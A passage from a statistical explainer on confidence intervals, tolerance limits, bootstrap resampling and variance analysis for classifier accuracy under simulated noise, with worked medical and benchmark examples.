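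Both versions assume that the accuracies follow a bell curve, which may not fit accuracies from a small test set well. For LDA under Gaussian noise, the range is 91.8% to 97.0%. With 48 test children, only two possible scores, 45 and 46 correct, fall within that range. A tester who has all 1,000 accuracies can avoid the problem by sorting them and taking the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

The tolerance limit of 38% in the table also assumes a bell curve. In 1941, the statistician Samuel Wilks published a method that doesn't need this assumption. The tester runs 59 repetitions and takes the lowest accuracy as the limit. Each run has a 95% chance of avoiding the worst 5% of outcomes, so the chance that all 59 avoid them is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. The chance that at least one run falls among the worst 5% is therefore more than 95%, and if one does, at least 95% of all possible runs are at least as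 accurate as the lowest one. With 58 runs, the chance of missing the worst 5% would be 5.1%, slightly too high for 95% confidence.

Higher coverage or confidence requires more runs. *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (2017) lists 299 runs for a limit that covers 99% of outcomes with 95% confidence, and 459 for the same coverage with 99% confidence.

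The lowest accuracy in 59 runs tends to be a pessimistic limit. Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, tested the equivalent upper limit on normally distributed data for nuclear safety calculations. The true 95th percentile was 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, but the highest of 59 values averaged 2.31. They recommended using the fourth-highest of 153 values, which reduced the average to 1.99. With 1,000 repetitions, a tester can get an even less pessimistic limit by using the 39th-lowest accuracy. *Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* (2026) attributes the pessimism to the fact that the limit has to be one of the observed values, so it usually overshoots the exact percentile.

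Later runs can also exceed a tolerance limit, so it is not a worst case. *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013) reports a simulation that drew 59 values and then 1,000 new sets of 59. In 234 of the new sets, the maximum was higher than in the original set. Before either set is drawn, the chance that a second set of 59 will have a higher maximum than the first is one half, because the highest of the 118 values is equally likely to be in either set.

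The number 59 applies only to a one-sided limit. According to *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems*, the range from the lowest to the highest value needs 100 runs to cover 95.3% of outcomes with 95% confidence. In *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025) feed randomly perturbed inputs to a neural network and record the lowest and highest value at each unit. They choose the number of samples with the one-sided formula, which gives 59 for 95% coverage and 95% confidence, but for a two-sided range 59 samples give only about 80% confidence.

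### The bootstrap, and accuracies near 100%

The percentile bootstrap replaces the multiplier with resampling. The tester draws *R* accuracies at random from the *R* observed ones, allowing repeats, and calculates their mean. The tester repeats this many times and takes the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the means as the ends of the interval. *Using the bootstrap to establish statistical significance for relative validity comparisons* cites the statisticians Bradley Efron and Robert Tibshirani, who recommend 200 resamples for a standard error and at least 1,000 for an interval. Resampling takes little compute because it reuses the observed accuracies and doesn't require running the classifier again.

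The bootstrap is most useful for quantities whose confidence interval has no simple formula, such as the median. *Waste not, want not*, which re-examines an earlier simulation of methods for grouping samples, recommends the median and percentiles when accuracies are not symmetric around their mean.

The percentile bootstrap doesn't make up for having too few runs, though. For the hospital's five accuracies, it gives an interval of 83.6% to 88.4%, about 40% narrower than the *t* interval. It's narrower because the bootstrap only resamples the same five numbers and has no equivalent of the larger *t* multiplier for small samples.

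The *t* interval and the bootstrap both work poorly when accuracies are near 100%. Suppose five runs on 50 patients give 100% four times and 98% once. The mean is 99.6% and the *t* interval is 98.5% to 100.7%, although no accuracy can exceed 100%. If all five runs give 100%, the standard deviation is zero, so the *t* interval has zero width. The bootstrap interval also has zero width, because every resample is identical.

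Five perfect runs are weak evidence that errors are rare, although the calculated interval may have zero width. If 45% of runs contained an error, all five would be perfect about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ = 0.05). An exact binomial method, such as Clopper–Pearson, accounts for this by giving an interval with nonzero width even when every run is perfect.

Even a longer test can miss rare failures. Suppose a classifier scores 100% in 99% of runs and 60% in the rest, so its long-run mean is 99.6%. A test with 50 repetitions has a 61% chance of including no bad runs, in which case the estimate would be 100% with an interval of zero width. The normal formula becomes reliable only when the test has enough repetitions to include a fair number of the unusual runs.

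### Planning the number of repetitions

To plan a test, decide how wide the interval may be and work backwards. If *h* is the largest acceptable half-width, then

*h* = 1.96 × SD / √*R*, so *R* = (1.96 × SD / *h*)²

For example, if the between-run standard deviation is 0.07 (seven percentage points) and the target is ±0.005 (half a point), then *R* = (1.96 × 0.07 / 0.005)² ≈ 753 repetitions. Because the ratio is squared, halving the interval's width takes four times as many repetitions.

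| Between-run SD | ±1 point | ±0.5 points | ±0.1 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.33 points (LDA at *s* = 1) | 7 | 28 | 684 |
| 3.2 points (the hospital at *s* = 0.5) | 39 | 154 | 3,842 |
| 7 points (about LDA at *p* = 1) | 189 | 753 | 18,824 |

The smallest entries are slightly too low because short lists need the larger *t* multiplier. For example, seven repetitions should be ten, and 28 should be 30.

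The standard deviation is unknown before the test, so testers usually estimate it from a short pilot run at the noise level where accuracy varies most. In a worked example, Morris and colleagues used a small initial simulation to estimate that the standard deviation was at most 0.2. They wanted a standard error below 0.005, so they needed (0.2/0.005)² = 1,600 repetitions. The pilot should not be too small, because a standard deviation estimated from *R* runs has a relative error of about 1/√(2(*R* − 1)), which is 35% for five runs and 7% for 100. If the pilot underestimates the standard deviation by a third, the calculation gives fewer than half the repetitions needed.

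Without a pilot, a cautious guess for the standard deviation of accuracy across repetitions is √(0.25/*n*), where *n* is the number of test cases. This is the standard deviation of the share of heads in *n* coin tosses, and for 48 cases it is 7.2 percentage points. Accuracy can vary more than this only if errors on different cases tend to occur in the same repetitions.

Few researchers plan this way. Of the 87 studies in the review that reported their number of repetitions, only four justified it, one of them mainly by the need to keep computing time reasonable. The most common choices were 500 and 1,000, which are adequate for many purposes, but 100 can be too few. *How to check a simulation study* describes a method that should have had no bias but appeared to have a bias of −0.094 after 100 repetitions. The Monte Carlo standard error was 0.049, so the result was less than two standard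 errors from zero. The paper recommends running about 1,000 repetitions.

Some quantities, such as the share of runs that reach a certain accuracy, need more repetitions than the mean does. Each run counts only as a yes or a no, and the standard error of the share *P* is √(*P*(1 − *P*)/*R*). *Mixed-effects two-stage residual inclusion methods for individual patient data meta-analysis* gives the half-width for 1,000 repetitions as 1.35 points if the share is 95% and 3.10 points if it is 50%. Reducing the second figure to half a point would take more than 38,000 repetitions.

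If the interval is too wide, the tester can add repetitions, as long as they use new random numbers. Restarting from the same seed would only duplicate the first set of results, and counting them twice would shrink the interval by a factor of √2 without adding any information. Morris and colleagues recommend saving the state of the random number generator at the end of a simulation so that added repetitions can continue from there.

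The decision to add runs should depend on the width of the interval, not on whether the accuracy looks good. Someone who adds runs until the result is favourable will tend to report an accuracy that is too high by chance. To prevent this, *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) used a pilot to fix the number of repetitions in advance, at between 100 and 500 depending on the method. The researchers did not redraw any repetition, even one whose training data contained no cases of the outcome, and did not change the number of repetitions after seeing the main results.

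### Five runs in the dental simulation

*Evaluating the Managerial Feasibility of an AI-Based Tooth-Percussion Signal Screening Concept*, a 2026 study of simulated tooth-tapping signals, used five runs per condition and reported the mean and standard deviation. For five runs, the half-width of the *t* interval is 2.78/√5 = 1.24 standard deviations, which is larger than the "±" figure in the paper. The last column below is a new calculation.

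| Condition | Mean accuracy ± SD | 95% *t* interval |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 97.7% ± 1.0 | 96.5% to 98.9% |
| Three times the noise | 96.7% ± 0.9 | 95.6% to 97.8% |
| Twice the variation between teeth | 91.6% ± 1.5 | 89.7% to 93.5% |
| Both | 90.3% ± 1.3 | 88.7% to 91.9% |

The researchers interpret the small standard deviations as a sign that the trends are stable and not due to a favourable random split. That interpretation holds for the variation between teeth, which lowered accuracy by 6.1 points (95% interval 4.2 to 8.0, treating the runs as separate samples). When the noise was tripled, accuracy fell by 1.0 point, but the interval is −0.4 to 2.4, so five runs are not enough to show that the extra noise did any harm.

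*Waste not, want not* criticises the simulation it re-examines for also using only five runs per condition. It attributes the jagged lines in the published graphs to this small number, and argues that 100 runs would have made the results less dependent on the random seed. For the dental study, 15 to 38 runs per condition would have been enough to give intervals of ±0.5 points, if its standard deviations are about right.

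### Pooled predictions

A test with *n* cases and *R* repetitions produces *n* × *R* predictions, which can be treated as one large sample only if they are all independent. In that case, the standard formula for a proportion gives a standard error of √(*m*(1 − *m*)/(*nR*)). *Pitfalls and potentials in simulation studies* (2022) plans a simulation in a similar way. For a target standard error of 0.0001, it divides a variance of 0.2 by 10,000 test cases and by the square of the target, which gives 2,000 repetitions. This calculation is correct only if all 20 million predictions are independent.

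In a perturbation test they usually aren't, because the same cases return in every repetition. Let *q*ᵢ be the per-case success rate, the probability that the classifier gets case *i* right under a random perturbation. In a frozen design with separate noise for each case, the variance of accuracy between runs is

Σ*q*ᵢ(1 − *q*ᵢ) / *n*²

This is smaller than the pooled formula's *m*(1 − *m*)/*n* unless all the cases are equally difficult. Suppose the classifier always gets 43 of the hospital's 50 patients right and the other seven wrong. Every run then gives exactly 86%, but the pooled formula, applied to 250 predictions from five runs, would still give an interval of ±4.3 points.

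Pooling can also make the interval too narrow when errors are correlated across cases, for instance because a badly calibrated instrument reads too high for every patient on the same day. To simulate this, the tester draws one random shift per repetition and applies it to all the cases. If the patients are equally difficult and *ρ* is the correlation between the outcomes of any two of them, the variance of accuracy grows by a factor of 1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*. With 50 patients and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 5.9, so the correct interval is 2.4 times as wide as the pooled one. Retraining the classifier for each repetition has a similar effect, because all the test cases in a repetition then depend on the same classifier.

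For Gaussian noise at *s* = 1 in the 2022 results, pooling would treat 1,000 repetitions on 48 children as 48,000 independent predictions. The interval would be too wide for LDA, with a half-width of 0.21 points instead of 0.08, and too narrow for partial least squares-discriminant analysis (PLS-DA), with a half-width of 0.25 points instead of 0.29.

The remedy is to calculate one accuracy per repetition and apply SD/√*R* to those accuracies. The repetitions are independent of one another even when the cases within them are not, so the formula works for separate noise, shared noise and retraining alike. (Neither calculation covers the uncertainty from the choice of test cases, which is far larger with only 48 children.)

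### Paired draws

Giving two classifiers the same noisy data makes a comparison more precise, but only if the analysis keeps the pairs together. Suppose the hospital tests a rival classifier on the five noisy data sets that it used at *s* = 0.5:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current classifier | 86% | 90% | 84% | 88% | 82% | 86.0% |
| Rival | 84% | 88% | 80% | 86% | 80% | 83.6% |
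| Difference (points) | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2.4 |

The differences have a standard deviation of 0.89 points and a standard error of 0.4, which gives an interval of 1.3 to 3.5 points in favour of the current classifier. Ignoring the pairs and combining the two separate standard deviations, 3.2 and 3.6 points, would give an interval of −2.5 to 7.3 from the same data. That interval includes zero, so it would not show a difference between the classifiers.

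The general formula for the variance of the difference is

SD<sub>A</sub>² + SD<sub>B</sub>² − 2*ρ* × SD<sub>A</sub> × SD<sub>B</sub>

where *ρ* is the correlation between the two classifiers' accuracies across runs. Pairing helps whenever this correlation is positive. To make the paired calculation possible for others, a tester has to publish the individual accuracies or the standard deviation of the differences. Separate means and variances, like those in the 2022 study, are not enough.

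The same idea works across noise levels. In each repetition, the tester can draw one set of random numbers and multiply it by 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0, so that a change in accuracy reflects the strength of the noise and not a different draw. Morris and colleagues similarly suggest using the same starting seed for different simulated conditions, so that their results are correlated.

### Many intervals at once

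A 95% interval fails to contain the long-run mean one time in 20, and a typical robustness study contains many intervals. A grid of 11 noise levels and six classifiers, the size Chuah and colleagues used for each noise type, has 66 intervals. On average, about three will miss the mean, and if they are independent, the chance that at least one misses is over 95%. A reader who searches the grid for the most surprising result is quite likely to find one of these misses.

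The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% chance of error equally among all the intervals. With 66 intervals, each is allowed a 0.076% chance of error, and the multiplier rises from 1.96 to 3.37. The interval for LDA at *p* = 1 would widen from ±0.43 to ±0.74 points. There is then at least a 95% chance that all 66 intervals contain their true values. This holds even if the classifiers share their noise draws, although misses then tend to cluster because an unlucky set of draws affects several classifiers in the same direction. A tester who only needs to find where accuracy first falls below a goal can use a less conservative sequence of tests.

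Chance does not explain every unexpected result, however. When noise replaced all the data, the six classifiers should have been guessing, yet three of the uncorrected intervals (for the support vector machine, PLS-DA and logistic regression) lie entirely above 50%. A likely reason is that guessing can have an expected accuracy slightly above 50%. If the test set had the same proportions of autistic and typically developing children as the full data set (83 to 76), a program that randomly labelled 60% of the children as autistic would be right 50.4% of the time.

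## Does a narrow interval or a small variance mean that the classifier is robust?

Neither a narrow interval nor a small variance is enough to show that a classifier is robust. An interval can be narrow because the tester ran many repetitions, and the variance in accuracy can be small because the classifier makes the same mistakes in every run. The variance between runs contains some information about robustness, but it is hard to interpret without knowing how much variance chance alone would produce.

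### Interval width

The tester chooses the number of repetitions, *R*, and the interval narrows as 1/√*R* for any classifier. In the 2022 blood-test study, Gaussian noise at *s* = 1 hardly affected linear discriminant analysis (LDA) but lowered the random forest's accuracy by 7.0 points. With the standard deviations from that study, ten repetitions would give LDA an interval of about ±0.95 points, and 1,000 repetitions would give the random forest one of ±0.32. LDA's interval would then be three times as wide, even though the noise affected it less. A classifier that is only guessing can also have a narrow interval, as LDA does when all values are replaced (50.0% to 50.8%).

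Readers easily mistake a precise average for results that vary little. In *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*, Zhang, Heck and colleagues describe three randomized experiments on this mistake, which even experts make. In *How visualizing inferential uncertainty can mislead readers about treatment effects* (2020), people who saw 95% confidence intervals overestimated a treatment's effect compared with people who saw intervals for individual outcomes.

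If two classifiers are tested with the same number of repetitions, the widths of their intervals are proportional to their between-run standard deviations, so comparing the widths amounts to comparing the variances.

### The variance of a frozen classifier

Chuah and colleagues measured a classifier's sensitivity by the variance of its accuracy over 1,000 corruptions, and reported it next to the mean accuracy. They argue that a classifier whose accuracy varies a lot under weak noise is unlikely to do well on new data. To judge whether a variance is large, we need to know where it comes from.

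Let *X*ᵢ be 1 if the classifier gets case *i* right in a given run and 0 if it gets it wrong. *X*ᵢ equals 1 with probability *q*ᵢ, the per-case success rate, so its variance is *q*ᵢ(1 − *q*ᵢ). Accuracy is the sum of these values divided by *n*, the number of test cases. If the classifier stays fixed and each case gets its own noise, the outcomes are independent and their variances add up:

Var(*A*) = (1/*n*²) Σ*q*ᵢ(1 − *q*ᵢ)

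A case contributes most to the variance when the classifier is equally likely to get it right or wrong (*q*ᵢ = 0.5). A case that the classifier always gets wrong contributes nothing, just like one it always gets right.

The average of the squares *q*ᵢ² equals *q̄*² + *V*, where *q̄* is the mean success rate (the mean perturbed accuracy) and *V* is the variance of the success rates across cases. The formula therefore becomes:

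Var(*A*) = (*q̄*(1 − *q̄*) − *V*) / *n*

Since *V* cannot be negative, the variance is at most *q̄*(1 − *q̄*)/*n*. It reaches this ceiling when all cases have the same success rate, and it falls as errors become concentrated in particular cases. Three imaginary classifiers for the hospital's 50 patients show how much it can differ at the same mean accuracy:

| Per-case success rates | Mean accuracy | Between-run SD |
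|---|---|---|
| 43 patients at 100%, 7 at 0% | 86% | 0 points |
| 38 at 100%, 10 at 50%, 2 at 0% | 86% | 3.2 points |
| All 50 at 86% | 86% | 4.9 points |

The middle row matches the hospital's results at *s* = 0.5. These classifiers are all equally accurate under noise, so a smaller standard deviation here does not mean higher accuracy. The variance measures how consistently a classifier labels the same patients correctly or incorrectly.

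In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure consistency and robustness separately for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with software tools. They run each task several times under identical conditions and calculate its success rate *q*. The task's consistency score is (2*q* − 1)², which equals one minus the variance *q*(1 − *q*) divided by its maximum of 0.25. An agent that fails a task every time therefore gets a perfect consistency score. Their robustness score is the accuracy under perturbation divided by the baseline accuracy, capped at 1.

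### The variances in the 2022 study

The 2022 study had 48 children in its test set, so the maximum variance for a classifier that is right half the time is 0.25/48 = 0.0052. When noise replaced all the values, the six reported variances ranged from 0.0043 to 0.0052. The researchers retrained the classifiers at every repetition, but the formula is still a good approximation here because the outcomes for different children are almost independent when the test data are pure noise.

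These variances provide almost no information about the classifiers. A variance estimated from 1,000 runs has a relative standard error of about 4.5%, so five of the six are within two standard errors of the variance that coin tossing would give. The support vector machine (SVM) has a lower variance, 0.0043, possibly because an SVM trained on noise often gives most children the same label, which would not make it more robust. For example, a program that labelled a random 71% of the children as autistic would have a variance of 0.71 × 0.29/48 = 0.0043.

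Chuah and colleagues write that the random forest's accuracy varied most under replacement noise. At *p* = 1, however, the neural network has the highest variance, 0.00517 compared with 0.00499 for the forest, though a difference that small could easily be due to chance. They also found that the variance rose roughly linearly as noise replaced more of the data. The fall in mean accuracy explains part of this rise because it raises the ceiling on the variance. With 48 cases, the ceiling is 0.0012 at 94% accuracy, 0.0042 at 72% and 0.0052 at 50%.

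The variances are more informative for Gaussian noise at *s* = 1. The ceilings and percentages below are new calculations from the published figures.

| Classifier | Mean accuracy | Ceiling | Reported variance | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDA | 94.4% | 0.00110 | 0.000178 | 16% |
| SVM | 93.8% | 0.00121 | 0.000135 | 11% |
| Random forest | 84.7% | 0.00270 | 0.00267 | 99% |
| PLS-DA | 91.1% | 0.00169 | 0.00218 | 129% |
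| Logistic regression | 95.4% | 0.000914 | 0.000338 | 37% |
| Neural network | 95.1% | 0.000971 | 0.000365 | 38% |

LDA's variance is about what we would see if one or two of the 48 children had an even chance of being misclassified in each run and the outcomes for the others never changed. A classifier that got different children wrong in every run could have the same mean of 94.4%, but its variance would be about six times as large. Together, the high mean and the low variance are good evidence that this noise seldom changed LDA's labels.

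The random forest's variance is almost exactly at the ceiling. Its outcomes could be independent only if every child were about equally hard to classify, which is unlikely. More plausibly, some of the variation affected many children at once. The variance of partial least squares-discriminant analysis (PLS-DA) is above the ceiling by too much for sampling error to be a likely explanation, so its outcomes are probably not independent either.

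### Variation shared across cases

When outcomes are not independent, the variance has a second part, the sum of the covariances between different cases:

Var(*A*) = (1/*n*²) (Σ*q*ᵢ(1 − *q*ᵢ) + Σ<sub>*i*≠*j*</sub> Cov(*X*ᵢ, *X*ⱼ))

A variance above the ceiling means that these covariances are positive on balance, so in some repetitions the classifier gets many cases wrong together. This can happen when the classifier is retrained. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the same condition for tests of language models. The formula for independent cases holds when each question gets its own random draw, but not when the randomness comes from a training seed. For PLS-DA, the shared part of the variance is at least 0.0005, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points.

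Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, used this comparison to find out whether some training runs produce better networks than others. For each of several training lengths, Jordan trained the same network design 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, changing only the random seed. Jordan then compared the standard deviation of test accuracy with the value that the formula for independent errors predicts.

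After 64 passes through the training data, the formula predicted a standard deviation of 0.145 percentage points, and the actual value was 0.149. Most of the variation was therefore luck with individual test images. Jordan confirmed this by splitting the test set in half. The quarter of networks that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other. After four passes, the formula predicted 0.22 points but the actual value was 0.56, so some of these networks really were better than others.

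Jordan also proved that the excess variance, multiplied by *n*/(*n* − 1), is an unbiased estimate of how much accuracy on the whole population of cases varies between runs. This estimate can separate two classifiers more clearly than the raw variance does. Jordan fine-tuned (trained further for a specific task) two sizes of the language model BERT 1,000 times each. Test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.80 points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger one, while the estimates for the whole population were 0.21 and 2.08 points, a tenfold difference. An image classifier's accuracy also varied more between training runs when the test images were unlike the training images, with estimates of 0.034 points for ordinary photographs and 0.257 for sketches.

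These experiments varied the training seed and added no noise to the test data, but the same calculation works for a retrained perturbation test. They support Chuah and colleagues' view that a high variance can be a warning, if it exceeds what independent errors would produce. A hospital that analyses samples in batches would want to know that a whole batch can go wrong at once, even if the average is good.

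More variance can be an advantage when the predictions of several networks are combined, though, because networks that make different mistakes can correct each other. Jordan weakened the CIFAR-10 training in two ways, by removing 80% of the training images or by removing data augmentation (random changes to the images during training). Both versions had a mean accuracy of 87.5%, but the variance was 3.5 times as large without augmentation. When Jordan combined the predictions of many networks, those trained without augmentation reached 91.2%, compared with 89.8% for those trained on fewer images.

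### Accuracy loss and the coefficient of variation

A program that labels every blood sample "no disease" is useless, but its output never changes. If 30 of a hospital's 50 patients are healthy, the program's accuracy is 60% in every run, so the variance is zero and the confidence interval has zero width.

Measuring the loss of accuracy doesn't solve this problem. The program scores 60% with or without noise, so it loses nothing and would get a perfect 1 on Rabanser and colleagues' robustness score. When reported with the clean accuracy, the loss is still a more direct measure of robustness than the variance, because it shows how much the noise lowers accuracy on average.

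Another option is the coefficient of variation (CV), which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. Dai and Berleant (2021), in *Benchmarking Robustness of Deep Learning Classifiers Using Two-Factor Perturbation*, used it to compare 27 image classifiers (three network designs, each trained separately on nine training sets). They tested every classifier on clean images and on 68 altered sets, most of which combined two changes, such as rotation and random black and white pixels. Their CV measures how much accuracy varies across these 69 conditions, not across repeated draws of the same noise. A low CV means accuracy is similar in easy and hard conditions.

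A ResNet50 network trained on images with two kinds of noise had the lowest CV of the classifiers, 0.12%, but also the lowest mean accuracy, 81.97%. The same design trained on clean images had a CV of 2.56%, yet its accuracy in its worst condition, 85.46%, was higher than the noise-trained network's accuracy in its best, 82.18%.

Consistency and accuracy improved together for AlexNet, an older design. Training it on the same two kinds of noise lowered the CV from 2.28% to 1.04% and raised mean accuracy from 85.25% to 89.67%. Across all 27 classifiers, however, the correlation between CV and mean accuracy was only 0.10. Dai and Berleant plot mean accuracy against CV and count a classifier as more robust if it has both a higher mean and a lower CV. They also advise comparing standard deviations only between classifiers with similar means, which would prevent mistakenly preferring the low-CV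 ResNet50.

### Choosing the most stable model

Developers often have several models that do about equally well on a small validation set (data set aside for choosing between models). Zhang, Tran and Weng (2025), in *Intervention Efficiency and Perturbation Validation Framework*, propose choosing among them with repeated perturbations. Their method scores each frozen model on 100 perturbed copies of the validation set and selects the model whose 25th-percentile score is highest. They describe this as the model with the most stable performance, but it may not be the one whose scores have the lowest variance.

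If the scores follow a bell curve, the 25th percentile is the mean minus 0.67 standard deviations. A one-point rise in the standard deviation therefore lowers it by 0.67 points, while a one-point drop in the mean lowers it by a full point. With single runs of the hospital's test, a classifier with a mean of 86% and a standard deviation of 3.2 points would have a 25th percentile of 83.8%, which is higher than that of a classifier that always scores 82%. The program that always answers "no disease" would have a 25th percentile of 60%.

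The size of the penalty depends on the simulation's settings. In the experiments, each perturbed set contains seven noisy versions of every case, which divides the standard deviation of accuracy by √7 and reduces the penalty to a little over a third of the single-run figure. The researchers also prove that as the validation set grows, a model's scores converge to a single value, which is its performance on the perturbed population. In that limit, the 25th percentile equals the mean.

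In the simulated data, only one pair of the five features carried information, and the task was to pick the model that used that pair. With 50 cases and classes that were hard to separate, the framework picked the right model in 42 to 65 more of the 5,000 data sets than ordinary validation did, a gain of about one percentage point. With 100 cases, ordinary validation was slightly better in a few settings.

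The gains on real patient data look larger. The measure was how many more true cases a chosen model would find than random selection if doctors could treat only 10% of patients. On cervical cancer data, the framework chose the better model in 60.0% of comparisons and ordinary validation did in 26.7%, with ties in the rest. On breast cancer data, the figures were 52.0% and 20.0%.

These results are for the noise level that gave the framework its largest advantage on the external test data, so they are probably too favourable. They rest on only 30 and 25 comparisons. A sign test, which estimates how often chance would produce such an uneven split of wins, gives two-sided p-values of about 0.08 and 0.10, before correcting for the choice of noise level. On the cervical cancer data, stronger noise removed or reversed the advantage in most settings. The experiments also don't show whether penalising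 variation helps, because they compare the 25th percentile with a single score on clean data rather than with the mean of the perturbed scores.

### Success rates for individual cases

A tester who saves every prediction can estimate each case's success rate and see which cases the noise affects. These rates would distinguish the three imaginary hospital classifiers, which would matter if the doctors took three fresh measurements from each patient and used the majority label. The classifier with a success rate of 86% for every patient would then reach 94.7% accuracy, while the one that always misses the same seven patients would stay at 86%, although its between-run variance is zero. Those seven might also share a trait, such as age or a particular form of the disease, which the hospital could investigate.

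The steadier classifier could be preferable for a different use. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) defines a worst-case score as the share of tasks on which a system succeeds under every perturbation tried. Over five runs, the classifier that always misses the same patients would score 86%, and the one with the same success rate for every patient would average 47%. The score tends to fall as the tester adds runs, so scores can be compared only between tests with the same number of runs.

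Individual predictions also give a much better estimate of the variance when cases are independent. Wang simulated five runs on 100 toss-up questions and estimated the between-run variance both from the five overall scores and from the variation on each question. The estimate from the overall scores was about 500 times as variable. A tester with the overall scores and the individual predictions can also subtract the variance that independent errors explain from the total, to see how much variation the cases share. For the random forest in the 2022 study, this would show whether whole repetitions went badly or the noise made every child about equally hard to classify.

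## Which sources of uncertainty does the interval leave out?

A Monte Carlo interval reflects only the randomness of the noise draws. It leaves out how the result would change with other test cases or training data. It also doesn't account for the possibility that real errors follow a different pattern from the simulated noise, or that real conditions change in ways no noise model imitates.

### The choice of test cases

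The hospital tested its classifier on 50 patients but wants to know how it will do on future ones. If the 50 are a random sample of future patients, the estimated mean accuracy varies for two reasons. Another sample would contain patients who are easier or harder to classify, and a limited number of noisy runs gives only a rough estimate of each patient's success rate, *q*ᵢ. For a frozen classifier with separate noise for each patient, the variance of the estimated mean is

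Var(*q*ᵢ) / *n* + mean of *q*ᵢ(1 − *q*ᵢ) / (*nR*)

More repetitions shrink the term that contains *R* towards zero. The term Var(*q*ᵢ)/*n* stays the same until the tester adds patients.

We can estimate both terms from the hospital's five runs at *s* = 0.5, which had a mean of 86% and a between-run variance of 0.001 (with accuracy as a fraction). Multiplying this variance by the 50 patients gives 0.05 for the mean of *q*ᵢ(1 − *q*ᵢ). That mean and Var(*q*ᵢ) always add up to *m*(1 − *m*), where *m* is the mean accuracy. Here the sum is 0.12, so Var(*q*ᵢ) is about 0.07. An interval for new patients would then have these half-widths:

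| Patients | Repetitions | Predictions | 95% half-width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | ±9.6 points |
| 50 | 5 | 250 | ±7.9 points |
| 50 | 1,000 | 50,000 | ±7.4 points |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | ±4.8 points |

A single run on 200 patients would tell the hospital more about future patients than 1,000 runs on 50.

The same calculation works for linear discriminant analysis (LDA) in the 2022 blood-test study. At *s* = 1, Chuah and colleagues reported a mean of 94.4% and a variance of 0.000178, with 48 children in the test set. Multiplying the variance by 48 gives 0.0085, and subtracting that from *m*(1 − *m*), which is 0.0529, leaves 0.0443 for Var(*q*ᵢ). Dividing by 48 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 3.0 points and a half-width of 6.0 points.

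This assumes that the outcomes for different children are independent. If they share some of the variation between runs, Var(*q*ᵢ) is larger, and the half-width could be as much as ±6.5 points. The Monte Carlo interval for the same result is ±0.08 points, which is more than 70 times narrower. (Adding 6.5 points to 94.4% gives more than 100%, so a formula for proportions such as the Wilson interval is better here. It gives about 84% to 98%.)

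For some classifiers, the published mean and variance are not enough to separate the two terms. With partial least squares-discriminant analysis, the subtraction gives a Var(*q*ᵢ) of −0.024, which is impossible because a variance can't be negative. This happens because the children's outcomes partly vary together from run to run, and the published figures don't show how much. For the random forest, the figures are compatible with a half-width of 1.1 points if the outcomes are independent and 10.1 points if the same children are always misclassified together.

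### Resampling whole cases

A tester can avoid this problem by keeping the full table of results, with one row for each test case and one column for each repetition. Each cell holds a 1 if the classifier was right and a 0 if it was wrong. The average of a row estimates that case's success rate, and the average of a column is the accuracy in that repetition. For 48 children and 1,000 repetitions, the table has only 48,000 cells.

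The percentile bootstrap interval can include uncertainty from the choice of test cases if the tester draws *n* whole rows at random with replacement, each containing all *R* results for one test case, instead of drawing single accuracies.

The tester should resample whole rows rather than individual cells. If the hospital had 1,000 repetitions and resampled the 50,000 cells separately, its interval would be about ±0.3 points, as though it had tested 50,000 patients. *Advancing Biosensing Through Artificial Intelligence*, a review of AI in diagnostic sensors, similarly warns that repeated spectra, images or heartbeats from one patient are not equivalent to independent patients. If the noise is shared across patients, or the classifier is retrained each time, the tester should resample the columns as well.

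An interval from simulated perturbations can be much narrower than one from resampling patients. *AI-guided additive scoring model for differential diagnosis of primary liver cancer* measures performance by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition scores higher than one without it. Resampling the patients 1,000 times gave a mean AUROC of 0.90 and a 95% interval from 0.807 to 0.968. The researchers also perturbed the biomarkers 500 times at each of three noise levels. The mean AUROC was 0.89 at every level, with a standard deviation of at most 0.015. A Monte Carlo interval for these means would be no wider than ±0.0013, about 60 times narrower than the interval from resampling patients.

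For the pancreatic cancer test in *Development of a blood-based extracellular vesicle classifier*, the AUROC ranged from 0.962 to 0.971 across the 100 perturbed data sets, while the 95% interval from resampling patients was 0.953 to 0.986. Both results come from the 650 patients whose data the developers used to build the classifier. In a separate group with 30 cancer patients, the test detected 27 (90.0%, interval 74.4% to 96.5%). The lowest sensitivity in the perturbed data sets was 89.6%, so a reader who saw only those results could easily overlook how uncertain the sensitivity is.

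### Benchmark and generalized accuracy

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction for large language models in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on a benchmark's fixed set of questions, while generalized accuracy is its performance on all similar questions. The hospital's Monte Carlo interval describes the equivalent of benchmark accuracy, because it concerns the same 50 patients.

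Keller and colleagues tested 22 models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. They didn't need to add noise, because a language model can answer the same question correctly on one trial and wrongly on the next. They compared three ways of calculating an interval:

- The simple average takes the standard deviation of the question scores and divides it by √*n*.
- The "regression-free" method also averages over questions, but uses several trials of each question to estimate the uncertainty.
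- A generalized linear mixed model (GLMM) is a regression that estimates the models' abilities and the questions' difficulties together.

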